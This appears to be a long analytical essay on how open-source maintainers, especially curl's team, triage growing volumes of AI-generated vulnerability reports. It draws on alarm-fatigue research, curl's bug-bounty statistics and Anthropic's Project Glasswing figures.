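When a finding comes without a working reproducer, the reviewer has to estimate how likely it is to be true, and the obvious evidence is how earlier findings from the same source turned out. The result of each check therefore affects how closely the reviewer looks at the next finding.

### Learning from each check

Suppose a maintainer has checked 12 AI-written reports and found 2 of them real, which puts p at about 17%. In the earlier illustration with half-hour checks, the best policy was to dismiss findings with less than a 10% chance of being true, accept those above 83% and check the rest. The maintainer therefore checks the next 20 reports, but only one is real. The estimate falls to 3 out of 32, or about 9%, and the maintainer starts dismissing reports unchecked.

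Suppose the AI tools improve until half of their reports are real. A maintainer who still checks 4 of the next 20 would find about 2 real ones, which raises the estimate to 5 out of 36, or 14%. That is enough to start checking again, and the 4 checks take only two hours. The estimate is still far too low, because the 32 old results outweigh the 4 new ones. A maintainer who knows the tools have changed should give the old results less weight.

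A good record can also lead people to stop checking. In curl's November 2026 batch, 91% of the findings identified something worth fixing, but a reviewer who accepted them all unchecked would have added a vulnerability to the code.

### The cry-wolf effect

Alarm researchers use the term "cry wolf" for people responding less to alarms after false ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event, and most of the resulting alarms are false. People then trust the alarms less and respond more slowly or not at all.

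Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while a display warned them of possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the display gave more false alarms, the pilots complied with its warnings less often. They also did better at the tracking task, presumably because they gave the warnings less attention.

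A single false alarm may be enough to slow people's response to later warnings. In *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers were warned about approaching emergency vehicles three times. The third time, drivers whose first two warnings were true moved over faster than those who had already received a false alarm. Drivers who had received two false alarms were no slower than those who had received one.

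Hospitals have similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that covered alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Staff sometimes ignored or deliberately disabled alarms that could have indicated a deteriorating patient.

But false alarms don't always have this effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar data for 497 alerts, 47% of which were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false alarm rates. In one study,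 false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

How hard an alert is to check might explain some of these differences. An air traffic controller is already watching the aircraft and can quickly see whether two are converging, so the alert's past record matters little. A driver who can't yet see the ambulance has much less evidence to check the alert against. If this is right, false reports should damage trust most when a finding takes hours to check, and a good reproducer should make the reporter's record less important. However, none of these studies tested that explanation.

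The alarm research applies only loosely to code review. People usually have seconds to respond to an alarm and soon learn whether it was true, while a reviewer can spend hours on a finding and may never learn that a dismissed one was real. Findings also contain specific claims that a reviewer can judge individually, whereas alarms sound much alike. The research makes it plausible that false reports reduce the attention given to true ones, but we can't infer from it how many false reports a maintainer will tolerate.

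### The decline at curl

Stenberg has published figures on vulnerability reports to curl for years, so we can compare their quality with the project's response. In April 2019 the project started a bug bounty on the HackerOne platform, paying people who reported vulnerabilities. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports, of which the team had confirmed 15.4% as vulnerabilities and another 19.4% as ordinary bugs (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). The team could usually dismiss the worst reports in minutes, and Stenberg called the bounty an "undisputed success".

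Some AI-generated reports had already taken longer to check. *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* describes how Stenberg spent 19 minutes reading the code three times in search of the invented WebSocket overflow, then questioned the reporter until the afternoon. But such cases were still rare. According to totals Stenberg posted in spring 2025, six years into the bounty, the team had marked only 11 of 520 reports as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated material. It had confirmed five of the 43 reports received since October, or 12%.

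Stenberg had lost patience by May 6, 2025, when he announced that curl would require reporters to declare whether they had used AI and would instantly ban anyone who submitted slop. In the same statement, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, he said curl had not yet received a single valid security report made with AI help.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that by early July, only about 5% of the year's reports had turned out to be real vulnerabilities, and about 20% were AI slop. Three or four people each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. At a confirmation rate of about 5%, the team spent 30 to 240 hours per confirmed vulnerability. At the earlier rate of 15.4%, it would have spent 10 to 78 hours. Some team members had only about three hours a week for curl.

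The team kept checking reports despite the effort involved. This was probably reasonable. Stenberg estimates that curl has around 30 billion installations, so missing one serious flaw could do enormous damage. Continuing to check also meant that the team would notice if the reports improved.

On January 26, 2026, Stenberg announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the programme would stop at the end of the month. It had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid out over $100,000, but since the start of 2025 the confirmation rate had been below 5%. Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the incentive to submit made-up reports. He also blamed worse reports from people, including many who argued hard for a finding's severity but rarely helped to fix anything. The project would continue to ban and publicly ridicule people who submitted slop.

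### Good and bad AI reports at the same time

The first accurate report that seemed to come from AI arrived from Google's Big Sleep team on August 11, 2025, three months after Stenberg had written that there were none (Stenberg, 2025, *A new breed of analyzers*). In September, researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with the AI tool ZeroPath. Stanislav Fort of the security company Aisle also reported a real vulnerability and later sent more lists.

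Stenberg was impressed. The tools had found telnet code that violated the telnet protocol and a memory leak that people had overlooked for over a decade. The maintainers made about 50 fixes from Rogers's first list. In his weekly email of October 17, 2025, Stenberg wrote that they had worked through 809 possible issues from ZeroPath and Aisle, and had confirmed and fixed about 15%.

That is a lower success rate than the bounty had before 2025, when about 35% of reports identified either a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. Yet Stenberg welcomed the lists and complained about the HackerOne reports, so precision can't be the whole explanation. He says remarkably few items on the lists were complete false positives, and even rejected ones often contained some insight. Many were real but too minor to fix. The lists also presented their items as possible defects, so the maintainers probably had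 fewer exaggerated claims to refute. They could also discuss doubtful cases with two people they had come to know.

Good and bad AI reports continued to arrive together. In the week before December 13, curl received six reports on HackerOne. Two were clearly slop and one was real. All three vulnerabilities then waiting for publication had been discovered with AI tools. The following week, curl received twelve reports on HackerOne and confirmed no vulnerabilities, although good reports were also coming in, some by email. In the week after that, the team confirmed one of nine reports. One report was 736 lines long when 20 would have been enough.

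### The recovery

It wasn't clear at first whether ending the bounty had worked. On February 4, 2026, Stenberg posted that the change might not make much difference. By February 12 the number of reports had fallen, but some slop was still arriving through GitHub, where curl had moved its reporting. The project returned to HackerOne on March 1 without restoring the rewards. Stenberg (2026) wondered in *curl security moves again* whether the move might bring the slop back.

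It didn't. In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem. Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at or slightly above the level before AI reports became common. Almost every report now involved AI. Stenberg's email of April 18 puts the average at one report every 20 hours, which allows a rough comparison with earlier years:

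| Period | Reports per week | Confirmed as vulnerabilities | Confirmed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 1.7 | 15.4% | 1.1 |
| January to early July 2025 | about 2 | about 5% | about 0.4 |
| April 2026 | about 8 | 15–16% | about 6 |

The confirmation rate understates the improvement, because more of the unconfirmed reports identified ordinary bugs. Such reports made up about 43% of the total for much of 2026, compared with 19.4% in the years to October 2024. Including confirmed vulnerabilities, close to 60% of reports identified a real problem, up from about 35%. By November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, almost as many as in nearly seven years of the bounty.

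The maintainers' attitude changed too. In October 2025, Stenberg found GitHub's Copilot "mostly underwhelming" as a reviewer, and curl didn't use it. By May 2026, the project was using Copilot and another AI reviewer on its pull requests, and Stenberg wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that their comments helped the team avoid adding new bugs. AI scans had also led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

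Some of curl's users objected to AI on ethical grounds and told the project to ignore AI-written reports. Stenberg replied on October 22, 2026 that this would leave users vulnerable, since the reports were "typically accurate and correct, even if much too wordy". He no longer called them slop, because the word implies that the content is wrong.

The project still enforced its rule against slop, and on August 14 it banned a researcher whose AI seemed to have badly misled them. But the maintainers had reason to use the rule less often. They now expected an AI report to describe something that really happened in the code, though they still doubted its claims about severity.

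### Judging reports by their source or tone

When most AI reports were bad, the maintainers looked for ways to recognise them without a full check. The simplest was to ask reporters whether they had used AI. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk Stenberg gave on February 1, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it.

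Some reporters who had used AI probably denied it, because anyone who answered "yes" could expect a series of questions testing whether they understood the report. People with valid AI-assisted findings had the same reason to hide how they found them. This weakens Stenberg's statement that no valid report had used AI. The curl team could also recognise careless use far more easily than careful use, so some earlier valid reports may have involved AI without the team knowing.

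Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, and HackerOne's reputation scores didn't deter people who had no reputation to lose. A reporter's record is useful only if maintainers can link it to that person. They could do this for curl's best reporters, such as Harry Sintonen, who had earned 25 of the first 69 rewards. But most reports come from people who have never contacted the project before, so the maintainers can judge them only by what they know about similar reports.

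The remaining clue was how a report was written. Stenberg's slides for the February talk list signs of AI text, including excessive politeness, perfect English, capitalised titles, emoji and too many bullet points. He had warned in January 2024 that such signs don't make a report wrong, since people who aren't fluent in English may use AI to translate a real finding. He also predicted that maintainers would learn to dismiss reports because of these signs.

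Signs that a report is false, such as AI-sounding text, can be useful for a while and then become misleading. Suppose 5% of reports are real, and AI-sounding text appears in 90% of the false ones but only 20% of the real ones. An AI-sounding report then has about a 1% chance of being real, and any other report about a 30% chance. Later, 15% of reports are real and nearly everyone uses AI, so the style is equally common in real and false reports. An AI-sounding report now has a 15% chance of being real. A reviewer who knows that 15% are real, but still judges the style by the old rates, would put the chance at 4% and dismiss a report that is worth a half-hour check.

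These figures are invented, but curl went through a similar change. By December 2025, a ban on AI-discovered flaws would have rejected all three vulnerabilities waiting for publication. In a June 2026 guide for reporters, Stenberg wrote that it rarely matters to the maintainers how someone found a problem, only whether it is real and how serious it is.

### How far the curl case can be generalised

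curl was unusual even among projects that paid for reports. HackerOne's data showed a sharp rise at curl in the year before the bounty ended, while report numbers at comparable programmes, such as those for Ruby, Node and Rails, stayed mostly flat or fell slightly. The recovery seems to have been more widespread. When Stenberg asked on social media in April 2026, people from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, said they saw the same trend. He called the poll unscientific, and people with nothing to report were less likely to answer.

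The timing makes it hard to say what caused the recovery. Between late January and early March, curl ended its rewards and moved from HackerOne to GitHub and back, while AI tools were improving. Slop stayed rare after the return to HackerOne, so the platform probably wasn't the main cause of the problem. Other projects had a similar experience, which suggests that better tools explain much of the rise in quality. But ending the rewards may also have driven away the people who sent the worst reports, and the available figures can't separate the two effects.

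The measurements are also imprecise. Stenberg put slop at about 20% of reports in July 2025 and at 30% to 70% in February 2026, noting that the exact rate was hard to assess. His public list of slop reports had 36 entries by late November 2025, but he left out many others that he only suspected were slop.

The confirmation rate depends on what the team counts as a vulnerability. On April 17, 2026, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability and then decided the same day that it was just a bug. The project later raised its requirements for low-severity vulnerabilities, so a report confirmed in 2024 might have counted as an ordinary bug in late 2026. A fall in the rate after that change wouldn't necessarily mean that the reports had become worse. The share of reports that identified any real problem, whether a vulnerability or a bug, is a better measure for comparing years because reclassifying a report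 doesn't affect it.

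## When findings outnumber the people who can check them

By 2026, close to 60% of the reports curl received identified a real problem, yet its maintainers were under more pressure than when many reports were worthless. When reports are more accurate, checking each one is more worthwhile, but the team has no more time to check them.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a project receives one report a day and each takes six hours to check. That is 42 hours of work a week. If the maintainers have 20 hours a week between them, they fall 22 hours further behind every week. After 12 weeks the backlog is 264 hours, or 44 reports, and a new report waits about 13 weeks before anybody looks at it.

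The backlog grows whenever:

reports per week × hours per check > hours available per week

This condition doesn't depend on precision. If every check takes six hours, the team falls behind just as fast whether the reports are all true or all false. To keep up, it has to bring the average check below 2.9 hours, check only three reports a week or find another 22 hours.

More plausible reports can make the backlog worse because they take longer to check. Suppose five of the week's seven reports are obviously made up and take five minutes each to dismiss, while the other two take six hours each. The team can manage that week's work, which is about 12.5 hours. If AI tools improve until all seven reports are plausible and take six hours each, the work rises to 42 hours.

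These figures are invented, but they are close to curl's. Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quotes a May 2026 post in which Stenberg said curl was getting more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Six hours per check is within the range he gave for 2025. Stenberg wrote that the quality of reports was higher than ever, that he was working more than he ever had, and that his wife had raised concerns about his hours.

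A full queue also changes which findings are worth checking. The break-even precision assumes that the reviewer has time to spare, but when time is short, checking one finding leaves less time for others. A finding that has a 60% chance of being true, would save 5 hours if true and takes half an hour to check gains 2.5 hours on average, or 5 hours per hour of checking. One that has a 15% chance of being true, would save 50 hours and takes 6 hours to check gains 1.5 hours, or a quarter of an hour per hour of checking. Both are worth checking on their own, but a team with only 20 hours a week may never get to the second.

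### Cheap to send, expensive to judge

Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, argues that AI has cut the effort of writing and sending a report to almost nothing, so the report's validity matters much less to the sender. Suppose one report in 100 earns a $1,000 reward. A sender who spends a full day on each report makes about $1.25 an hour, while one who spends ten minutes makes $60 an hour. If each check takes an hour, recipients spend 100 hours checking for every reward they pay, however quickly the reports were written.

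Ellis helped build Bugcrowd, which sorts vulnerability reports for other companies. Its queues, like many others, were meant never to dismiss a real vulnerability, so a skilled person checked every plausible report. That worked while plausible but wrong reports were rare. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, because a false alarm wastes an hour, while a wrongly dismissed report leaves the flaw open and may drive away the person who found it.

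Invalid reports can take more time to check even as their share of submissions falls. According to Ellis's account of a conference talk by Joe Miller, Microsoft's submissions have risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month, while the share with nothing to fix has fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist, so about 2,400 such reports a month take at least that many hours. At the old volume of roughly 1,000 reports, even the peak rate would have produced only about 420 of them.

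The penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues measured how much an LLM adds to the work of judging findings. They matched 40 testers into 20 pairs, mainly by experience, and randomly chose one member of each pair to use an AI agent, Claude Code running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical copy of the same network. Experts then went through the reports and accepted only distinct findings that the evidence supported:

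| | With an LLM | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings for the experts to judge | 411 | 139 |
| Accepted | 306 | 112 |
| Excluded | 105 (25.5%) | 27 (19%) |
| High or critical findings per tester | 9.4 | 4.1 |

The testers with an LLM produced 173% more accepted findings, and the extra model use cost only about 5% of what the testers were paid. Precision fell slightly, but the experts had almost three times as many candidates to judge. (The excluded ones weren't all false, since the experts also rejected claims that merely extended another finding.)

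The evidence was also scattered. The 20 testers with an LLM left 2,250 logs and other files, and the experts often had to piece together several of them to judge one finding. Yu and colleagues recommend that tools link each claim to the actions and output that support it.

The testers in this experiment attacked running systems and could show what they had broken into, whereas a code reviewer often starts with only a suspicion. The experiment covered one network and one model. The number of candidates tripled, but nobody reported how long the experts took, so we don't know whether their hours tripled too.

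### From candidate to patch at Anthropic

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on April 7, 2026, to find flaws in important software with its Mythos model. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix their own products quietly. For open-source software, Anthropic publishes how many findings have reached each stage. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) gives most of the figures for May, and Anthropic's dashboard gives those for November:

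| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

"Reported" here means that Anthropic told the maintainer privately, which it also calls "disclosed". The columns aren't strictly comparable, because before the November update Anthropic stopped counting many of its reports after discovering that they duplicated its other findings.

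Between the two dates, the scans added about 640 candidates a week, while the outside firms reviewed about 190. By November, about 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by an outside firm nor sent to a maintainer. At the same pace, the firms would need almost three years to review them, even if Anthropic stopped scanning. Many may not be worth reviewing, since any distinct crash or suspected flaw counts as a candidate.

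Confirmed findings also have to wait. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 reports had gone to maintainers by this route. Some of the remaining 4,100 or so were probably already known, but Anthropic says it has many confirmed bugs it hasn't reported because it lacks the capacity.

Maintainers then have to fix what they receive. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked the company to slow down. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Maintainers could be overloaded, but a large batch of recent reports would also lower the share.

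### 629 patches or 217?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took this number from Anthropic's ledger, a public list of findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Each entry begins as a cryptographic fingerprint of the finding's details, so outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed them.

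Cornelißen found that the 217 findings marked "fixed" in the ledger are among the 629 that Anthropic lists as patched. The 629 include every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows of a released fix, whether or not the maintainer replied. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic withholds a finding's details until its disclosure window closes. VulnCheck found 442 CVE identifiers for flaws attributable to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low.

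VulnCheck's 0.6% fix rate compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, including those not reported to maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. Maintainers had patched at least 629 of the 5,087 findings they had received, or 12%. That is double the 6% in May, but nearly 4,500 reported findings still have no known patch.

VulnCheck also misreads the ledger's duplicates, which rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, as evidence that other people found and fixed the flaws first. According to Anthropic's glossary, however, a "duplicate" is a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Findings that match a problem someone else had already reported can appear among the 419 "withdrawn" entries instead. The duplicates still make work for maintainers, because Anthropic had already reported many of them.

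### Why 90.6% and 11% can both be right

VulnCheck also uses curl's results to question Anthropic's true-positive rate. In May, Anthropic reported that 90.6% of 1,752 reviewed findings were valid. In November, curl's maintainers confirmed only 11% of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner had reported to them. The two figures answer different questions:

| | Anthropic's figure from May | curl's figure from November |
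|---|---|---|
| Findings | 1,752 | 45 |
| Model's severity rating | High or critical | 44 low, 1 medium |
| Judges | Outside security firms, or Anthropic in a few cases | curl's maintainers |
| What counted as a success | A real flaw, even if already known or unlikely to be fixed | A vulnerability under curl's rules |
| Success rate | 90.6% | 11% |

If we count every finding that identified something worth fixing, curl's rate rises to 91%, almost the same as Anthropic's. Anthropic's rate falls to 62.4% if we count only the findings that reviewers confirmed as high or critical, the severity the model had given all 1,752.

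The outside firms can reproduce a flaw and estimate its severity, but Anthropic learns only after sending the report whether a maintainer plans to fix it. The severity of findings also depends on the code being scanned. Before the upload flaw in September, every vulnerability found in curl for several years had been low or medium in severity, so a new scan was likely to turn up minor problems.

Neither figure is wrong, but the 90.6% is little help to a maintainer estimating how much work a batch will bring. Anthropic counts a finding as a success when the maintainer judges it to be an ordinary bug, even if the maintainer spent hours deciding that it wasn't a vulnerability.

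### Who pays for each solution

Some responses to the shortage reduce the total amount of checking, but most shift the burden to somebody else. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic tries to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it many findings. This spares maintainers, but known flaws stay open longer, so users bear the risk that an attacker finds the flaws first. In May, Anthropic had 827 confirmed high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities that it hadn't yet been able to disclose.

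The same policy will give maintainers less time to fix flaws. Anthropic currently waits 90 days before it publishes details. For reports sent from January 1, 2027, it aims to publish after 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, or when a patch comes out if that is sooner. A maintainer who fixes one serious flaw every two weeks could fix six in 90 days but only two in 30. Maintainers can ask for another 14 days if a fix is under way, but Anthropic will have to send its reports more slowly if it wants small projects to meet the new deadlines.

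Senders can also check findings themselves, as Microsoft and GitHub did in their pilot with six projects. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning effort that double-checks every finding and attaches evidence before reporting it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, which have fixed 80% of them. The checks take time, so it can send fewer findings, which is good for maintainers but leaves some flaws unreported.

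Supplying fixes doesn't remove the maintainers' work either, because they still have to read each patch, and a wrong one can take longer to judge than the original finding. By late October 2026, the security company Trail of Bits had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them (23%), and another 213 fixes were waiting for a decision. The merged share is higher than on Anthropic's dashboard, but the projects and the flaws differ.

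Anthropic has also shifted some of the checking to open-source projects. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company couldn't validate findings as fast as its models produced them. Projects that join OSS Scanner therefore get the models' findings sooner, without human review, but have to do the checking themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) says the service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

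Few projects are likely to be in that position. At six hours each, the 45 findings that curl received in one email would take a team with 20 hours a week more than three months to check. curl's maintainers reached initial verdicts within days, so they must have worked faster, longer or both. The project had chosen to join, and Stenberg expected that other people with AI tools would otherwise have reported the same flaws separately. He later wrote that it seemed reasonable to reconsider if the findings remained so trivial.

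Paying people to triage findings adds hours without asking volunteers to work more. According to 量子位's *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026), a Chinese press report, Anthropic pledged to donate $4 million to open-source security and provide $100 million in model credits when it launched Glasswing. At Contrast Security's assumed rate of $72 an hour, $4 million would pay for about 9,000 six-hour checks, enough for a quarter of Anthropic's candidates. The credits are worth far more, but they pay for computation, and the shortage is of people to check the findings.

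Anthropic has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project, to help maintainers sort reports. Hired reviewers can reproduce crashes and remove duplicates, but they can't easily decide whether a strange combination of curl's options matters, because that takes experience with the project. Money is therefore most useful if it pays existing maintainers for more of their time or gives new ones time to learn the project.

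Most users of open-source software never pay for it, according to an article for the Association for Computing Machinery described by Zorz (2026) in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*. Funding is also uneven. The Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million.

### A month without reports

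curl's maintainers tried a more drastic solution and refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026. A notice on the project's HackerOne page told people to come back in August. In a post on the same blog as *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes what happened. One person emailed him a report anyway, and he ignored it.

The maintainers felt relief within days. They took holidays, reviewed proposed features that had been waiting, and improved the documentation. Stenberg said the pause was possibly the project's best decision in a long while. Several other projects followed its example.

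The CVE programme had warned curl that its rules require a response within 72 hours for some critical vulnerabilities. Stenberg thought the risk was small and said another organisation could issue an identifier in an emergency, but none had to. curl had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the pause, but no new customers signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users weren't worried, though they may also have expected somebody else to pay, or not known about the pause.

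A pause saves work only if some of the reports never arrive. If people held back one report a day for 31 days and sent them all in August, curl would face 186 hours of checking, at six hours per report, on top of August's own reports. Stenberg expected a backlog with more duplicates than usual, and reports were again arriving in an "avalanche" by October. But the maintainers also recovered, which may help them keep working on the project.

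Users bore the risk of the pause. The curl maintainers received the report of the high-severity upload flaw on September 15 and shortened the next release cycle from eight weeks to six to fix it sooner. If Anthropic's researcher had found the flaw on July 1, the report could have gone unread for a month. Stenberg said he would be surprised if attackers had gained from the pause, but acknowledged that nobody knew yet.

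Other organisations restrict AI-assisted reports or people with a poor reputation, and some accept only one report at a time from each person. Ellis accepts such limits as a way to gain time but thinks they are wrong in the long run, because a vulnerability is a risk no matter who finds it. Ellis would rather give researchers better training and tools.

### Checking minor flaws in public

Since October 26, 2026, curl has asked people to use its public issue tracker to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities. Only reports of high and critical ones stay private. Stenberg says the high volume of reports was the sole reason for the change, which he describes as part of a survival strategy.

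Security teams usually keep flaws secret until a fix is available, so only a few people can work on them. With public reports, anyone can help assess a claim, write the fix or work out which versions are affected. Stenberg also hopes public reports will help catch incomplete fixes before a release. Each time curl announces a vulnerability, researchers point AI models at the fix to look for similar mistakes, and he would rather they did this earlier.

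As Stenberg acknowledges, publishing a report doesn't reduce the work it requires. Publishing helps only if outsiders do enough of that work. In the example with seven six-hour reports a week, a team with 20 hours could keep up only if outsiders did more than half the work. Outsiders may also add work, since the maintainers have to read their comments and judge whether their arguments are right.

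Attackers can read the tracker too, so they now learn about minor flaws before users get a fix. Stenberg calls this unfortunate but unavoidable, and says it is why the most serious flaws stay private. Someone could also post a serious flaw publicly by mistake, but Stenberg thinks this is unlikely because researchers almost never understate the severity of their findings.

### Do outside reports still deserve priority?

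curl's new rule treats most vulnerability reports much like ordinary bug reports. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues for going further. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, believes that maintainers are free to ignore ordinary bug reports, but long taught new team members that security reports were an exception. The people who sent them offered rare insight and kept the flaw secret while the maintainers fixed it. In return, maintainers owed them a quick response and credit.

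Valsorda thinks AI has removed both reasons. Maintainers can now run a model and find much the same flaws themselves, so an outsider's insight is no longer scarce. Attackers can do the same, so keeping a report secret protects users less than it used to. The hard part is deciding which findings are real, and a stranger can't help much because the maintainers have no reason to trust the stranger's judgment. Outside reports are then about as useful as findings from the maintainers' own scan, and shouldn't take priority.

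Valsorda found this conclusion uncomfortable. Days earlier, he had argued that curl's planned pause went too far, but while writing the essay he could no longer think of a reason why answering reports was the best way to protect users.

The argument is strongest for flaws that many tools find, since ignoring one of several identical reports loses little. But Galea Curmi and Wilde's comparison of models showed that tools differ in what they find. In the penetration-testing experiment, testers without an LLM made 16 findings that nobody in the LLM group did, including ten of high severity and one critical. A maintainer who relied on one model would miss some flaws that outsiders could report.

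A stranger can also save the maintainer time by sending a working reproducer, because the maintainer can run it rather than take the stranger's word. Valsorda's point about trust applies better to questions a reproducer can't settle, such as whether the behaviour matters to anyone.

Stenberg told users who wanted curl to ignore AI-written reports that the project has to deal with real vulnerabilities however people find them. He added that no law requires curl to fix its flaws, but its reputation depends on doing so, and some of its maintainers sell support that includes secure releases.

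Valsorda and Stenberg disagree less than they appear to. Valsorda proposes only to choose which possible flaws to examine first, without giving outside reports special treatment, not to leave real flaws unfixed. Stenberg insists on dealing with real flaws, but he also stopped accepting reports for a month. Both face the problem that nobody knows whether a reported flaw is real or serious until somebody has examined it.

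A quick first look may be enough to set priorities. Stenberg says that over the last few years, curl's team could quickly tell that more than 90% of reports were below high severity. If this takes 15 minutes per report, a team that receives seven a week spends less than two hours on it and has 18 hours left for the reports that might be serious. Ordinary bugs and minor vulnerabilities can then wait, whether they came from a stranger or from the team's own scan. The risk is that the team underestimates a flaw whose consequences take hours to work out, as those of the upload flaw did.
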